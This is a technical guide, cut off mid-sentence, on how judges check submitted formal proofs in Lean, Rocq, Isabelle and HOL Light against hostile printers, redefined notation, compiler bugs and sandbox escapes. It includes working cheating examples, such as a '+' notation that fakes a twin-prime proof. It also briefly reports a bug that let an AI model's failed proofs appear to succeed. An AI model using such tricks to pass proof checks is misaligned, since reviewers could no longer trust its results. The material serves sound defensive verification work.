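To see more of the statement, a judge turns on the settings marked "off" and turns off the ones in bold. Isabelle needs no setting for coercions because it prints them as ordinary functions, such as `int n`.

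Lean's `pp.all` affects only the display settings that nobody has set individually. If a submitted file contains `set_option pp.explicit false`, adding `set_option pp.all true` further down leaves the implicit arguments hidden. Lean's settings expire at the end of a file, so a judge can avoid this by importing the submission into a new file, in a project the judge configured. Rocq's `Printing All` does override the individual settings for implicit arguments, coercions and notation, but it doesn't turn on the display of universe levels or change the limit on the depth of printed terms.

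### Reading the full output

A judge can miss the important part of a statement even when everything is displayed. In the sum of eleven 2s, the instance for addition appears ten times. A submitter could replace one of the ten with an instance that adds 1 to the result. The default display would hide the change, and the full display would show it only as one unfamiliar name among roughly 200 items. Isabelle's manual similarly warns that `show_consts` can produce "enormous" output because the same constant often occurs at several types.

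It is usually easier to reveal one kind of information at a time:

```
set_option pp.numericTypes true in
#check half
```

A judge can repeat this with `pp.funBinderTypes` and `pp.coercions.types`, looking for one kind of surprise on each pass. These settings keep ordinary notation, so the formula remains readable. Instances are harder to inspect this way. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean stops using unexpanders when `pp.explicit` is on, so the setting that shows the instances also removes the plus signs. The list of constants is a better starting point for checking instances.

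Lean also has an experimental compromise, `pp.analyze`, which adds types and implicit arguments where it estimates that a reader or parser would need them. A user in an August 2024 Zulip Chat Archive thread recommended it but warned that it was imperfect. Pu (2025), in *pretty printing that preserves types*, suggested that the printer could test its own output and switch to the raw term wherever the readable version would change the meaning. Earlier in the same thread, Aaron Liu had cautioned that complete accuracy was hard to achieve, citing unusual instances as an example.

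Editors provide another way to see one detail at a time. When Lean prints a term, it links each piece of text to the part of the internal term it came from, so a judge can hover over the `≤` in `¬3 ≤ 4` to see the instance. Isabelle's editor attaches types to its output in the same way, which makes `show_types` unnecessary there, according to its manual. But the links work only in live output. In a January 2024 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Eric Wieser pointed out that readers of Lean's web documentation cannot click on the placeholder for a hidden proof. A screenshot or PDF has the same limitation.

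### What a submitter can alter

All of these methods rely on the printer, which a submitted Lean file can extend with its own delaborators. A delaborator also decides which part of the term each piece of text links to, so a hostile one can mislead a judge who hovers over a symbol. Lean's documentation describes a function that changes a setting for a single part of a term, which a delaborator could use to hide one instance while `pp.explicit` displays all the others. The Lean community's *Extra*, a guide to pretty-printing, explains that a delaborator should produce text that reads back as an equivalent term, but Lean does not enforce this. Importing the submission into a new file resets the settings but keeps the submission's delaborators.

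Rocq is less exposed because `Printing All` turns off the notations and shows the hidden coercions that an ordinary file can declare. Changing the printer itself requires a plugin written in OCaml, whereas an Isabelle file can contain programs that change how terms print.

A judge can print a suspicious Lean statement without using the submission's printing code by loading its theorems without its printing rules. In an August 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Yicheng Tao asked why a program that imported Lean's library displayed a theorem without notation. Kyle Miller explained that Lean keeps its printing rules in environment extensions, which are tables stored alongside the definitions. Tao's program had loaded the definitions but not the rules. A judge's program that does the same still reads a compiled file that Lean produced while running the submitter's code, and the Lean Language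 Reference warns that an attacker can craft invalid files of this kind to attack a tool that doesn't validate them.

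## Printed theorems that do not read back as themselves

A printer can also misrepresent a theorem through a fault of its own, even if the submitter hasn't changed any rules or settings. A tester can expose many of these faults with a round trip, which involves printing the theorem, parsing the output with the same imports, open namespaces and notation, and comparing the new internal term with the original.

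The parser or elaborator may reject the printed text (a **parse error**) or accept it but return a **different term**. Sometimes that term conflicts with something the system can prove, which is a **contradiction**.

A printed theorem is most dangerous when it reads back as a different but sensible statement that causes no contradiction, because the system reports no error and the reader has no reason to suspect one. A parse error, by contrast, stops anyone who tries to reuse the text, and text that leads to a contradiction usually looks absurd to a mathematician.

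### A round trip in Lean

This program tests a true theorem, that a natural number converted to an integer is never negative:

```
import Lean
open Lean Meta Elab Term

theorem nonneg (n : Nat) : 0 ≤ (n : Int) := by omega

#eval show TermElabM Unit from do
  let old := (← getConstInfo `nonneg).type
  let text := toString (← ppExpr old)
  let tree ← ofExcept (Parser.runParserCategory (← getEnv) `term text)
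  let new ← elabTerm tree none
  synthesizeSyntheticMVarsNoPostponing
  let new ← instantiateMVars new
  logInfo m!"{text}\n{new}\nsame term: {old == new}"
```

Lean prints the theorem as `∀ (n : Nat), 0 ≤ ↑n` but reads that text back as `∀ (n : Nat), 0 ≤ n`, a statement about natural numbers. The arrow makes the elaborator convert *n* to whatever type the context requires. The text does not specify integers, so Lean treats 0 as a natural number and leaves *n* unconverted.

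Limperg (2024), in *Roundtripping delaboration involving coercions*, reported this failure after a test of `aesop?`, a tactic that writes out proof scripts for users to paste into their files. Both versions of `nonneg` are true, so the change is harmless here, but it would matter for the integer theorem `↑n - 1 + 1 = ↑n`. If Lean read this as a statement about natural numbers, it would be false when *n* is 0, because natural-number subtraction stops at zero and the left side would equal 1.

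Limperg's program compared terms with `isDefEq`, which also accepts terms that become equal by calculation, such as `2 + 2 = 4` and `4 = 4`, so it can miss differences of that kind. The program above uses the stricter `==`, which still ignores the names of bound variables.

It also matters that the test goes through text, because Lean can introduce errors when it turns a syntax tree into characters. Limperg's program skipped that step by handing the printer's syntax tree straight to the elaborator. In *pretty print for elaborator input?*, a thread started by Glöckle (2024), Eric Wieser defined a constant called `«forall»`, whose quotation marks tell the parser to treat a keyword as an ordinary name. Lean printed it as `forall`, even with `pp.all` on, and rejected `forall` when Wieser typed it back in. Lean's documentation says only that the *syntax* produced under `pp.all` should read back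 correctly, and a syntax tree can record that `forall` is a name even when the printed text doesn't show it.

Mathlib's "ppRoundtrip" linter compares the source text of a command with the printed form of its syntax and warns if they differ substantially. This helps contributors format their code, but despite its name, the linter does not compare internal terms.

### Variables that look alike in HOL Light

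HOL Light's kernel treats two variables with the same name but different types as different variables, but the printer shows only their names. Adams found that the versions current in 2016 never printed types, so a theorem about a type with one element could appear to hold for every type.

Same-named variables can make a valid theorem look like a contradiction. HOL Light writes "for all" as `!`, "and" as `/\` and "not" as `~`. A user could prove this:

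```
|- (!y. y = x) /\ ~(!y. y = x)
```

The text appears to assert a statement together with its negation. In the internal term, the first `x` belongs to a type with one element, so everything of that type equals `x`. The second `x` is a natural number, and not every natural number equals it. When HOL Light parses the printed text, it gives both occurrences of `x` the same type, and the result is an actual contradiction.

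A variable can also share its name with a constant. Suppose a file defines the constant `X` as 0, and a user proves that some number is greater than `X`. If the user also names the variable `X`, HOL Light prints the theorem as follows, with `?` for "there exists":

```
|- ?X. X < X
```

The `X` before the less-than sign is the constant, and the `X` after it is the variable. The parser takes both as the variable, so it reads the text as the false claim that some number is less than itself.

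Names that contain spaces or symbols cause similar trouble. Adams gives a short OCaml program that creates a variable called `!y. y` and proves that it equals itself. The program then concludes that some number *x* equals the variable, which HOL Light displays as:

```
|- ?x. !y. y = x
```

This appears to state that one number equals every number. As in Hales's example, part of the displayed formula is really the name of a variable.

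HOL Light's parser cannot read some names. A user tried to define an operator called `-dd-->`, and the definition failed. Mark Adams (2012) explained in a mailing-list reply that the name mixes letters with symbols, so users have to build any term containing it with functions such as `mk_comb` and `mk_eq`. Parsing the printed form of such a term produces an error instead of a misleading statement.

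These names can arise by accident. Adams warns that a badly written proof program might generate irregular variable names, or names that match constants, and that these could end up in the final theorem or in a definition it uses. Large projects often contain thousands of lines of proof programs. An odd name is therefore reason for a judge to reject the display, but it isn't enough by itself to accuse the author of deception.

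The problem also occurs outside HOL Light. Adams reports ambiguous displays in Isabelle2014, Coq 8.4 and Mizar, which is based on set theory, and refers to Wiedijk's survey for examples. Dropped types are still a concern in Isabelle, as *Just Type It in Isabelle!* illustrates with the pair `(c, d)`.

### Names and omissions in Lean's output

Lean's kernel identifies bound variables by position, so the printer has to make sure their names don't mislead readers. With the setting `pp.safeShadowing` on, the printer may give two nested variables the same name, but only if the part of the formula inside the second variable's scope does not mention the first. The text then has only one reading, because each use of the name refers to the nearest variable with that name.

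During a proof, Lean also lists the variables and assumptions currently available. Lean's *Reading Proof States* explains that some are **inaccessible**, meaning the user cannot refer to them by name. This happens when a proof step creates an assumption without naming it, or when a later assumption takes the same name. Lean marks an inaccessible name with a dagger, as in `x✝`, and may add a number to tell several apart. The reader can see which variable is which, but has to rename the marked ones, for example with the tactic `rename_i`, before referring to them by name in a proof.

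A missing mark can make an error message impossible to understand. In *Inaccessible name bug*, Rossel (2022) had two variables whose names differed by a small raised 1 in the list of assumptions. The error message dropped the 1, so it reported that a proof had type `f m₂ = some w` where Lean expected `f m₂ = some w`. When Rossel named the variables `x` and `y`, the message showed the actual mismatch, between `some y` and `some x`.

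Lean also prints `⋯` in place of parts of large terms. By default, it omits most proofs inside a statement, terms nested more than about 50 levels deep, and whatever remains after it has visited 5,000 subterms. A judge who sees `⋯` in a statement should display the missing part before accepting the statement, by turning on `pp.proofs` or `pp.deepTerms`, or by raising `pp.maxSteps`.

Lean's documentation calls the analysis behind the option `pp.analyze` "neither sound nor complete". Its output may fail to read back correctly or may contain unnecessary annotations. In Limperg's test, the integer type disappeared even with the option on.

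Lean can also omit the types of numerals when it prints them. In the discussion *pp.analyze doesn't add type annotations to ofNat*, started by Nowak (2025), Kyle Miller defined a function `f` that accepts a value of any type. With `pp.analyze` on, Lean printed both `f (1 : Nat)` and `f (1 : Int)` as `f 1`. Miller, who works on the printer, wrote that the option had not been actively developed for a few years, apart from occasional maintenance to keep it working. Turning off a related setting, `pp.analyze.trustOfNat`, makes Lean add the types, but Lean then also prints `0 * 0` as `HMul.hMul (α := Nat) 0 0`. Robin Arnez suggested using `pp.numericTypes` instead.

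Notation from a library can lose information too. Nowak (2025), in *pp.analyze for summation notation*, stated that the numbers in `Fin 3`, which are 0, 1 and 2, add up to 3. Lean printed this as `∑ i, ↑i = 3`, leaving out the type of *i*, so a reader cannot tell which numbers to add. The problem was first noticed when a user could not get Lean to rewrite a goal that appeared to match.

| Lean's output | What the printer lost | Reported | Response |
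|---|---|---|---|
| `some w` for two different variables | the number after the dagger | May 2022, in a test build from April 28 | fixed within two days |
| `0 ≤ ↑n` | the integer type | May 2024 | new option `pp.coercions.types`, off by default |
| `forall` | the marks in `«forall»` | August 2024 | Miller confirmed the bug and said a fix was planned |
| `∑ i, ↑i = 3` | the type `Fin 3` | December 2025 | Nowak submitted a change to Mathlib |
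| `f 1` | the type of the numeral | December 2025 | Miller and Arnez suggested other settings |

Miller preferred adding a separate option to show the missing integer type rather than changing `pp.analyze`, because he wanted `pp.analyze` to add types only where the text needs them. The default output therefore still omits the type. A judge can use `pp.analyze` to make a statement easier to read, but should still run the round trip on the result.

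### Contradictions that are more than a printing fault

When a system displays an absurd theorem, a judge can check whether only the printer is at fault by trying to use the theorem in a proof. For example, the kernel stops with an error if a user tries to combine Wiedijk's theorems `X = 0` and `X = 1`.

Adams describes a trick in HOL Light that passes this test. At the time, OCaml allowed a program to change the characters of an existing string, and HOL Light stored the names of constants as strings. The program changes the name of the constant `T` (true) to `F` (false), then gives the kernel the theorem `|- T` as a proof of `F`. Because the names now match, the kernel returns the theorem `|- F`. The program then changes the first name back to `T`, which removes the evidence. The user is left with a theorem stating that false is true, from which they can prove anything.

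The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September 2026 also rests on a contradiction, but Lean displays its statement correctly, so printing the statement and reading it back would reveal nothing wrong. The fault was in the string-slicing function `String.Pos.Raw.extract`. The proof uses it to take a one-byte slice of the text "a truly marvelous proof", starting at an extremely large position. Lean's ordinary evaluator proves that the slice is empty, while `native_decide` adds an axiom that it is the whole text. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from this contradiction.

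Lean 4.33.1 showed blue check marks beside the result. The fault affected every stable version up to that one. The company found it while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6.

Trail of Bits stressed that this was not a kernel soundness fault. The kernel never ran the compiled function and drew only correct conclusions from the axiom. A proof that uses `native_decide` requires the reader to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and the additional axiom, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, records this dependence on the compiler. By contrast, Lean's developers had to correct the kernel after Patrick Hulin's discovery in July 2026.

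The compiled function returned the wrong answer and also had a memory-safety problem, so the repair came in two parts. One developer proposed a fix for the memory problem about 90 minutes after the report, and the Lean team merged it roughly three hours after the report. Five days after the report, another developer removed the remaining disagreement between the compiled function and its logical definition. Both changes are in version 4.34.0-rc1.

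Similar faults had appeared before. Irving (2025), in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, used one to prove `False` in Lean 4.25.0-rc2. With shorter names, the proof looks like this:

```
import Batteries.Data.UInt

def m : UInt64 := UInt64.ofNat UInt64.size - 1

theorem logic : m = 18446744073709551615 := by decide +kernel
theorem compiled : m = 1 := by native_decide
theorem bad : False := by simpa using logic.symm.trans compiled
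```

The type `UInt64` holds whole numbers from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and wraps around at either end. Its size, 2⁶⁴, becomes 0, and subtracting 1 gives the largest value, as `logic` states. The compiled code gave 1 instead. Henrik Böving fixed the fault within five hours, but a different user reported another fault that December. Wieser commented in the Zulip Chat Archive that `native_decide` was well known to have soundness bugs, but encouraged people to report them. A judge who does not want to rely on the compiler should therefore reject any proof whose axioms include a result from `native_decide`, even if all known faults in that version of Lean have been fixed.

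## Checking a submission against a statement written beforehand

A judge often knows in advance which theorem a submission is meant to prove. The judge can write the statement in their own file, called a **challenge file**, and leave the proof blank. The submitter supplies the same theorem with a proof, and a program compares the internal terms of the two statements. If the terms match, the submission's notation, names and display no longer matter. The judge only has to read the statement in the challenge file, which the submitter could not alter.

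### Identical text, different statements

Suppose a judge offers a prize for a proof of the twin prime conjecture and writes `Challenge.lean`:

```
import Mathlib

theorem twins (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) := sorry
```

A submitter sends back `Solution.lean`:

```
import Mathlib

def keep (a _b : ℕ) : ℕ := a
local infixl:65 (priority := high) " + " => keep

theorem twins (n : ℕ) :
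    ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) := by
  obtain ⟨p, h, hp⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes (Nat.succ n)
  exact ⟨p, h, hp, hp⟩
```

The two statements match character for character, but in the submission `p + 2` means `keep p 2`, which ignores the 2 and returns `p`. The theorem therefore means only that some prime is larger than *n*, which Euclid proved and Mathlib already contains.

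The Lean Language Reference recommends four checks, each stricter than the one before. Only the last catches this submission:

| Check | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| blue check marks, or a build without errors | the kernel accepts a proof of the statement, as this file's notation defines it | passes |
| `#print axioms twins` | the proof uses only the standard axioms | passes |
| `lean4checker --fresh` | the kernel accepts the stored terms a second time | passes |
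| `lake comparator` | the statement is the one in the challenge file | **fails** |

The first three checks begin after the elaborator has turned `p + 2` into `keep p 2`. The new term is legitimate and the proof about it is correct, and none of these checks has a second statement to compare the theorem with. lean4checker does not require the theorem to be present at all. In *A better Lean checker*, a discussion that Rute (2025) began, Mario Carneiro pointed out that a compiled file can be well formed and empty.

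The fourth check compares these two terms, shown here without the details of the numeral:

```
challenge:  Nat.Prime (@HAdd.hAdd ℕ ℕ ℕ (@instHAdd ℕ instAddNat) p 2)
solution:   Nat.Prime (keep p 2)
```

The statements agree up to the last `Nat.Prime`, whose argument begins with `HAdd.hAdd` in one and `keep` in the other, so the comparison fails. If the submitter had registered a new instance for addition instead, both arguments would begin with `HAdd.hAdd`, and the mismatch would appear at `instAddNat`.

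A more careful submitter could leave out `import Mathlib` and define a new `Nat.Prime` that holds for every odd number. Both statements would then contain the same constants in the same order. The comparison would still fail, because it also covers every definition the statement uses, directly or indirectly, and the bodies of the two `Nat.Prime` definitions differ.

### How comparator reaches a verdict

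The program behind the fourth check, comparator, is available through Lean's build tool, Lake. The judge describes the task in a file called `comparator.json`:

```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["twins"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"]
}
```

The judge then runs `lake comparator --paranoid`. The steps below come from Lean's documentation of the command and the *Comparator* page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages.

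1. **Build.** Lake compiles the challenge and the submission. Tactics in the submission can run any program, so Lake compiles it in a sandbox called bubblewrap. Code in the sandbox can use the system's tools but cannot see the judge's home directory, and it can write only to the project's `.lake` directory. It has no network access except while Lake downloads the libraries the project needs.
2. **Export.** A program called `leanexport` writes the terms from the compiled files as plain data. Lean loads a compiled file straight into memory and follows the pointers in it, so a malformed file could attack any program that loads it. Comparator avoids this by reading only the exported data.
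3. **Comparison.** Each theorem named in the configuration must have exactly the same statement in both exports, and so must every definition the statement depends on. Comparator also compares the basic declarations that the kernel treats specially, whether or not the statement mentions them.
4. **Axioms.** The proofs may use only the axioms on the judge's list.
5. **Replay.** Lean's kernel checks the exported submission again. The `--paranoid` option adds five more checkers, and all of them must accept.

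The comparison prevents a submission from using changed notation to pass off a different theorem as the intended one. The sandbox and export protect the comparison from code in the submission, which could otherwise rewrite the challenge file or interfere with comparator as it runs.

The command exits with code 0 if comparator accepts the submission, 1 if it rejects it and 2 if the check could not run. An automated judge should distinguish code 1 from code 2, since a check can fail to run for reasons unrelated to the proof, such as a missing sandbox. Lake also offers `lake check`, which uses the same sandbox and kernels but no challenge file, so it would accept the false proof of the twin prime conjecture.

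The process is slow compared with everyday Lean use. In *FRO's new verifier*, another discussion Rute (2025) began, comparator's author, Henrik Böving, reported that one proof of an Erdős problem took 20 seconds on a single processor core, with Mathlib already compiled.

### From lean4checker to comparator

Lean's users arrived at this design after finding gaps in simpler checks. Niels Voss collected much of the history in December 2025 in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, which Rute (2025) started. In September 2023 Jannis Limperg wrote a program that produced a proof of `False` that `#print axioms` did not detect. Sebastian Ullrich suggested rechecking the compiled files without running any tactics, and Voss believes this suggestion led to lean4checker.

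In November 2024 people found ways to cheat *Code with Proofs: the Arena*, a website where users submit programs along with proofs that the programs work. The site's developer, GasStationManager, then wrote SafeVerify, which compares a submission with a target file. Rob Lewis had already built a similar tool for grading students.

Rute argued in May 2025 that Lean needed an official tool of this kind. A recent bug had let an AI model's failed proofs appear to succeed, and Rute noted that lean4checker would not have been enough to catch it. The proposed tool would compare each submission with a reference statement and list the axioms each result depends on. Developers would treat a wrong verdict as seriously as a kernel bug.

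Carneiro suggested a simpler method, in which the judge defines a proposition such as `RiemannHypothesis` and the kernel checks that the submitted theorem proves it. This needs no new software, but Rute thought it would be awkward for students, benchmarks and problems that ask for a definition as well as a proof. Carneiro also doubted that comparing two separate files would be easy in Lean.

When Rute asked for a way to break SafeVerify, Carneiro observed that it did not check the files a submission imports. A submitter could therefore put malformed declarations in a second file and import it. GasStationManager replied that the website accepted only single-file submissions.

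Böving developed comparator at the Lean FRO, the organization that maintains Lean, and described it publicly in October 2025. The comparison and axiom checks took only 176 lines of code. Most of the running time was spent building and exporting the files safely. According to Reservoir, comparator was first intended for a series of AI mathematics competitions. Lewis's grading tool now also uses comparator to confirm its verdicts, according to the tool's Reservoir page.

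Reservoir's *SafeVerify* and an early copy of the source code by GasStationManager show how much more SafeVerify leaves to the judge:

| | SafeVerify | comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the submission | the judge does this first and has to provide a sandbox | runs in a sandbox |
| Compiled files | loads them into its own process | reads exported data instead |
| Imported files | trusts them | replays what the submission uses |
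| Kernels | Lean's | Lean's and any others the judge chooses |
| Axioms | the three standard ones, unless the judge edits the program | a list in the configuration |
| Unfinished definitions | detects them from `sorry` | the judge names each one |

SafeVerify is still a large improvement on lean4checker for a single file that the judge compiles safely. It would reject `twins` with the message "theorem type mismatch". For a submission with several files, comparator is better because it does not rely on the other files being sound.

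Carneiro had already built a proof system, Metamath Zero, around the same separation. It puts trusted statements and definitions in one file and untrusted proofs in another. A Lean file normally mixes the two, so a notation declared for a proof can change the next statement.

### When an honest proof does not match

Comparator requires a submission's statement to be the same term as the statement written beforehand, not just an equivalent one. Böving confirmed this when Joseph Myers asked whether it would accept terms that become equal by calculation. Myers noted that different imports can make Lean choose a different instance with the same meaning. A submission that states the right theorem would then fail.

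In *Does anyone use Comparator?*, a thread that Rute (2025) opened, Thomas Zhu described a similar check that the developers of the AI system Seed-Prover used to compare their proofs with the original statements. It was more lenient, accepting terms that were equal by calculation, but it still rejected a few correct proofs. One cause was the line `open Classical` before a theorem, which can change the instances that Lean selects. The developers inspected those cases by hand.

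A short bridge file often solves the problem. It repeats the judge's statement and proves it with the submitter's theorem:

```
import Mathlib
import Submission

theorem twins (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
  Submission.twins n
```

Comparator then treats this file as the solution. If the two versions of the statement are equal by calculation, the kernel accepts the last line as it stands. Otherwise, someone has to prove that the submitter's version implies the judge's. The benchmark in Reservoir's *lean eval* uses a fixed bridge for every problem, so solvers can organize their files as they like. The submission's notation could affect the text of the bridge, but comparator would detect that the bridge no longer matched the challenge.

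Technical problems can also keep a correct proof from passing the check. James Hanson spent much of a day on errors caused, at least in part, by mismatched versions of Lean and the export program. In a December 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Gross reported that comparator failed on a very small file involving `Quot.sound`, and Böving suspected the replay code. Errors like these take up the judge's time but do not let a false theorem through.

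### Definitions that the solver must supply

Some problems ask for an object as well as a proof. The judge can leave a definition blank and list it under `definition_names`:

```
def large : Nat := sorry

theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
```

A solver can define `large` as 38 and prove the inequality. Comparator checks that the definition's name, type and universe levels match the judge's, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. It cannot require the two values of `large` to match, because the judge's is blank.

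The judge still has to decide whether the definition answers the question. Reservoir illustrates the difficulty with a challenge that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true:

```
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry

theorem challenge :
    RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The judge wants the solver to fill in `True` or `False`. But a solver can pass every check by defining `ChallengeSolution` as `RiemannHypothesis` and proving that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore tells judges to have a person or another program examine every definition a solver supplies.

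How much this matters depends on the theorem. In *def-hole minimal example*, Morrison asks for a number `foo` and a proof that `foo = 37`, so the solver cannot choose a different value. For a yes-or-no question, the judge can avoid the blank definition by preparing two challenges, one for the statement and one for its negation, and accepting a proof of either. For other questions, Myers suggested that a person first read the proposed answer and copy it into the challenge. Comparator can then require an exact match.

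SafeVerify handles blanks less strictly. Suppose the target file contains a function `f` left blank with `sorry` and a complete function `g` that calls `f`. Because `g` depends on `sorry` through `f`, SafeVerify also lets the submitter change the body of `g`. A judge who wants to keep `g` fixed has to restructure the file, for example by making `g` take a function as input.

People have asked for comparator to do more. In January 2026, Mirek Olšák asked in the Zulip Chat Archive how a judge should handle disproofs. Böving had just said that comparator would get new options only for very good reasons, so that the meaning of its yes or no would remain perfectly clear.

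### Mistakes in the trusted files

If the judge leaves a condition out of the challenge or uses the wrong definition, comparator will accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Rute expected many challenges to contain mistakes and many proofs to arrive without a challenge.

For a proof without a challenge, Rute suggested extracting the theorem and its definitions from the submission into a short file. The judge then has far less to read, and comparator can confirm that the long submission proves what the short file states. But Böving called generating such files automatically from untrusted input "an easy trap". If the judge accepts the file without studying it, both sides of the comparison come from the submitter. Rute's safer alternative is to restate the theorem independently and use the original proof to prove the new version.

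A submitter who also supplies the project's configuration can make it download an altered Mathlib. The challenge and the submission will then use the same altered definitions, so their statements will match. Lean's documentation therefore lists the Lake configuration, its record of library versions and all the libraries they name among the things the judge must be able to trust.

A challenge with few imports is easier to check. Formal Conjectures, a collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, had more than 4,000 lines of supporting definitions and results that were not yet in Mathlib when Myers counted them. A judge who imports that collection may have to read some of those lines. In Reservoir's benchmark, solvers may import three additional libraries in their proofs, but problem statements may not import any of them.

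### Faults in the sandbox, exporter and kernels

Comparator also depends on the programs around it. Code that escapes the sandbox could alter the challenge or the verdict. Bubblewrap works only on Linux, so `lake comparator` is safe only there. The judge should not run it from an administrator's account. Experts who have another form of isolation, such as a virtual machine, can disable the sandbox.

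Comparator also has a rule that nobody should have compiled the submission beforehand. Boris Alexeev, who had used AI to work on Erdős problems, worried about this rule in December 2025 because authors compile their files constantly. The rule protects the judge's machine, so an author can compile a proof as often as necessary, provided the judge keeps the challenge elsewhere and runs comparator on a fresh copy. Chris Henson proposed deleting the `.lake` directory, but this would not repair a challenge file that hostile code had already changed.

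A fault in the exporter is more serious for the challenge than for the submission. The kernels check the exported terms, so even a corrupted export of the submission must contain a valid proof of the judge's statement to pass. A corrupted export of the challenge, however, could replace the statement itself. A judge can therefore let someone with more computing power export a very large submission, which Lake supports, but should export the challenge personally.

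A kernel bug can defeat the whole procedure. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) warns that an attacker could exploit Ramana Kumar's bug "even when using comparator", since the flaw lay in how the kernel judged the exported terms. Patrick Hulin's bug did not affect comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), because comparator never runs the submission's code in the same process as the kernel.

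The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes, including the fix for Kumar's bug. It marks one other as the fix for a soundness bug that affected comparator's users. Additional checkers such as nanoda offered protection, but Kumar had shown that one proof could exploit separate bugs in two checkers. The `--paranoid` flag makes such an exploit harder by requiring several programs to agree. For one of these programs, con-leche, a computer has verified a proof that set theory can model any set of declarations the program accepts. The Lean Kernel Arena, which tests checkers and ranks their results, includes others written in languages from Haskell to x86-64 assembly.

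### The same defence in Rocq and Isabelle

Rocq and Isabelle users can build a similar check from ordinary commands, along the lines that Carneiro suggested for Lean. In Rocq, the judge first compiles a file called `Challenge.v`:

```
Definition goal : Prop := forall n : nat, n + 0 = n.
```

After compiling the submission in a sandbox, the judge writes a second file:

```
Require Challenge Submission.

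Definition verdict : Challenge.goal := Submission.result.
Print Assumptions verdict.
```

Rocq accepts `verdict` only if `Submission.result` proves the proposition that the judge defined. Rocq fixed the meaning of `goal` before it loaded the submission, and `Require` without `Import` leaves the submission's notation switched off. A statement that equals the judge's by computation also passes, which is safe because the kernel has checked the proof against the judge's version. `Print Assumptions` lists the axioms the proof depends on.

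For a hostile submission, the judge should also run `rocqchk`, a separate program that rechecks compiled Rocq files. The judge should refuse any OCaml plugins, because Rocq would load them into the same process that gives the verdict.

An Isabelle judge can likewise define `goal` in one theory and prove it from the submitter's theorem in another:

```
theory Verdict
  imports Challenge Submission
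begin

theorem verdict: "Challenge.goal"
  unfolding Challenge.goal_def by (rule Submission.result)

thm_oracles verdict

end
```

The last command shows whether the proof depends on `sorry`, but it doesn't list axioms the submission declares, so the judge has to search for those.

This protects the judge less than the Rocq version does. Importing an Isabelle theory also imports its syntax, so Isabelle parses even the short text `Challenge.goal` with a grammar that the submitter may have changed. The submission can also run programs inside Isabelle. The judge should therefore reject submissions that contain `syntax`, `translations` or ML code, unless a program compares the stored terms in a process that hasn't run the submission.

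## Reading a statement and its definitions when no trusted version exists

A challenge file works only if the judge can state the theorem in terms they already trust. Many research theorems concern objects that no established library defines, so the submitter supplies the definitions along with the statement and the proof. Comparator then has nothing to compare those definitions with, so somebody has to read them. As Pollack pointed out, the reader can skip the proof. They still have to find the definitions that matter, display them accurately and understand them.

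### Building the reading list

1. Compile the submission in a sandbox and extract the internal term of the final statement.
2. List every constant in that term, then every constant in the definitions of those constants, and so on.
3. Stop wherever the list reaches a library the judge trusts.
4. Print the remaining definitions with a tool that the submission cannot alter.
5. Read them, beginning with those that use only the trusted library.

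This Lean program carries out steps 2 and 3 for the false version of Goldbach's conjecture, in which "prime" meant "odd":

```
import Mathlib
import Submission
open Lean

def trusted : List Name := [`Init, `Std, `Batteries, `Mathlib]

partial def visit (c : Name) : StateT NameSet CoreM Unit := do
  if (← get).contains c then return
  modify (·.insert c)
  if let some file ← findModuleOf? c then
    if trusted.contains file.getRoot then return
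  IO.println c
  let info ← getConstInfo c
  let mut parts := info.type.getUsedConstants
  if let .defnInfo d := info then
    parts := parts ++ d.value.getUsedConstants
  if let .inductInfo i := info then
    parts := parts ++ i.ctors.toArray
  for part in parts do visit part

#eval (visit `Submission.goldbach).run' {}
```

The program prints `Submission.goldbach` and `Submission.Nat.Prime`, so the judge has one statement and one definition to read. It looks inside definitions and data types but ignores the proofs of theorems, because a proof cannot change what a statement means. Named type class instances appear in the list because Lean stores them as definitions. An instance that the submitter wrote inside the statement has no name, so the judge also has to read the statement's full term.

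The program trusts any file whose name begins with `Mathlib`, and a submission could contain such a file. It runs in the same process as the submission's code, as does the shorter program for listing constants. A cautious judge can instead follow the dependencies in an exported copy of the terms and compare each library definition with their own copy.

### Adams's audit of the Kepler conjecture

In 2016 Adams proposed proof auditing, in which an independent expert examines a finished formalization. The auditor builds a "correctness case", modelled on the safety cases engineers prepare for safety-critical equipment. The auditor assumes that the team that wrote the formalization may have cheated. The auditor can still repair small mistakes, because the audit checks whether a formal proof exists, not whether the team's version is perfect.

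The auditor first runs the project in its own proof assistant and identifies the final theorem. The auditor then records the individual inferences, exports them and replays them in a second system. Finally, the auditor inspects the second system's display settings, its axioms, the theorem and every definition it depends on.

Only the inferences reach the second system. The project's scripts never run there, so they cannot alter its printer, and the auditor does not have to read them. But the second system must be able to display what it checked. Adams criticized Coqchk, Rocq's separate checker at the time, because it could list the names of the theorems it had checked but not their statements.

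Adams tried the method on the main text of Flyspeck, leaving out the three large computer calculations. The original scripts ran in 3.5 hours, and recording and exporting the proof took about seven hours. He then imported the proof into HOL Zero, which took six hours, and into a fresh copy of HOL Light, which took just over 30 minutes. The import added no axioms, and both systems displayed the same theorem as the original project, which is that the Kepler conjecture follows from three assumptions, one for each omitted calculation.

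Adams did not review the assumptions, because their definitions expand into enormous expressions, but he did read the definition of the conclusion. It represents a packing of spheres with radius 1 by the set of their centres. Let *N* be the number of centres inside a ball of radius *r* around the origin. The definition states that every packing has a constant *c* such that, whenever *r* is at least 1,

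*N* ≤ π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

The usual form of the conjecture states that the spheres fill at most π/√18 of space, or about 74%. To connect the two, Adams divided both sides by *r*³:
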